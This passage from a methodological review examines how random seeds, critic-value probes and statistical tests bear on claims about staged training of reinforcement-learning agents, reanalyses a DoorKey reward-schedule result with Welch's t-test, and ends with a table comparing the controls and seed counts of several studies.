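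$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of the prediction errors}}{\text{variance of the critic's estimates}}$$

If the estimates have a variance of 4 and the errors have a variance of 1, the two quantities explain 75% of the variance.

In feedforward agents that received their satiety as an input, satiety and time to the next meal together explained around three-quarters of the variance, and more in the task with the most complex pictures. In feedforward agents without that input, satiety explained almost nothing, as expected, since they had no way to know it. Their critics mostly followed the time to the next meal. In recurrent agents, the two quantities explained only a moderate share of the variance. Sokoloski and colleagues conclude that these agents' critics also depended on other features that mattered for survival.

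The recurrent agents also show why a critic can't replace a choice test. Their critics' estimates tracked satiety even though it wasn't an input, so the networks had evidently computed it from memory. Yet these agents wasted more food by eating when nearly full than the feedforward agents did. They didn't use the information in their networks to decide when to eat.

This method would suit a staged maze agent, although this experiment involved no staging and had only three runs per setting. A researcher could show the agent's critic one object at a time, vary the object's colour and shape, and compare how much of the variance in predicted return each explains in staged and mixed agents. A shift from colour to shape would be evidence about the return the critic predicts, but not about the agent's choices.

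### How much the seed decides

Ramanauskas and Şimşek show most clearly what chance alone can do. They started from a maze in which agents trained to reach a yellow line had preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Simplifying the maze cut a training run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. When choosing between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original study. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Both groups navigated competently.

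The colour channels are the likely reason. Pure yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. On a black background, a green line is invisible in the red channel, so an agent that relies on the red channel sees only the gem. An agent that relies on the green channel sees both objects and can go to the line. An apparent preference for shape may therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of channel early in training. Given a red line and a green line on black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between them.

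This explanation is incomplete. An agent's preference between the red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variance in its preference between the gem and the red line, and a few agents didn't fit the pattern at all.

If half of all seeds lead to each preference, one staged agent and one unstaged agent will differ half the time even when staging does nothing, so a comparison with one seed per group is almost worthless. Ten agents per group may still be too few. If 8 of 10 staged agents and 5 of 10 unstaged ones prefer shape, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 35% of the time. If the true rates were 80% and 50%, a researcher would need about 40 agents per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

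Detecting rare outcomes takes far more training runs. In one experiment with 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one agent was fully competent and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one run in 500 produces such an agent, ten runs have a 2% chance of including one, and a 95% chance requires about 1,500 runs.

### Is the best DoorKey schedule better than none?

We can apply these standards to the claimed advantage of evolved reward schedules. On DoorKey, the best schedule, found by L-SHADE, averaged 0.744, compared with 0.668 for the task reward alone. The standard deviations were 0.083 and 0.135, with ten seeds in each group.

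The standard deviation describes how much single runs vary. The *standard error* of the difference describes how far chance is likely to move the gap between the two averages:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.083^2}{10} + \frac{0.135^2}{10}} \approx 0.050$$

The observed gap is 0.076, or about 1.5 standard errors. Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal spreads, gives a p-value of about 0.15, and the 95% interval for the true gap runs from about −0.03 to 0.18. The schedule could be a little worse than no schedule or a good deal better, so the result doesn't establish an advantage. With the same averages and spreads, each group would need about 35 seeds for an 80% chance of a significant result.

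Even this calculation favors the schedule. One of the ten seeds used to test it was also used to find it, and the L-SHADE schedule was the best result of four searches. Each search could involve up to 180 full training runs, while the task-only agent got no comparable search over its settings. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba left out significance tests, saying ten seeds might be too few, but still expresses confidence that the evolved schedules did better on DoorKey.

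On KeyCorridor, the best schedule's lead is only 0.7 standard errors. The harm from the two worst evolved schedules is much clearer, as their average return was about 4.6 standard errors below that of the task reward alone. That figure is rough because most of their runs scored zero, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Controls and seeds in the main studies

No study in the table combines a staged schedule, a free-choice test, a mixed or shuffled comparison and several seeds per condition.

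| Study | What was staged | Value measured | Comparisons | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Young | The rewarded object | Revealed preference | One stage only; reversed order for red and black goals | 1 per sequence |
| Pak and colleagues | Capacity to learn, with weights frozen after rearing | Revealed preference | Real chicks; three intrinsic rewards; same freezing time throughout | 26 per algorithm and rearing condition |
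| Park and colleagues | Sparse, then dense reward | None; task score only | Always sparse; always dense; reversed | Several |
| Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba | Weights of three extra rewards | None; task reward collected | Task reward alone; equal weights; reversed | 10, including the search seed |
| Sam and colleagues | When safety text began | Compliance with harmful requests | Several start times, with unequal amounts of safety text | Possibly 1 per start time |
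| Wu and colleagues | Number and difficulty of pictures | None; accuracy only | All pictures from the start; reversed; random | 3 in most tests |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Order of documents | None; language tests only | Shuffled; reversed | 1 |
| Sokoloski and colleagues | Nothing | Predicted return | Different network designs | 3 |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Nothing | Revealed preference | Same training with new seeds | 100 to 512 per experiment |
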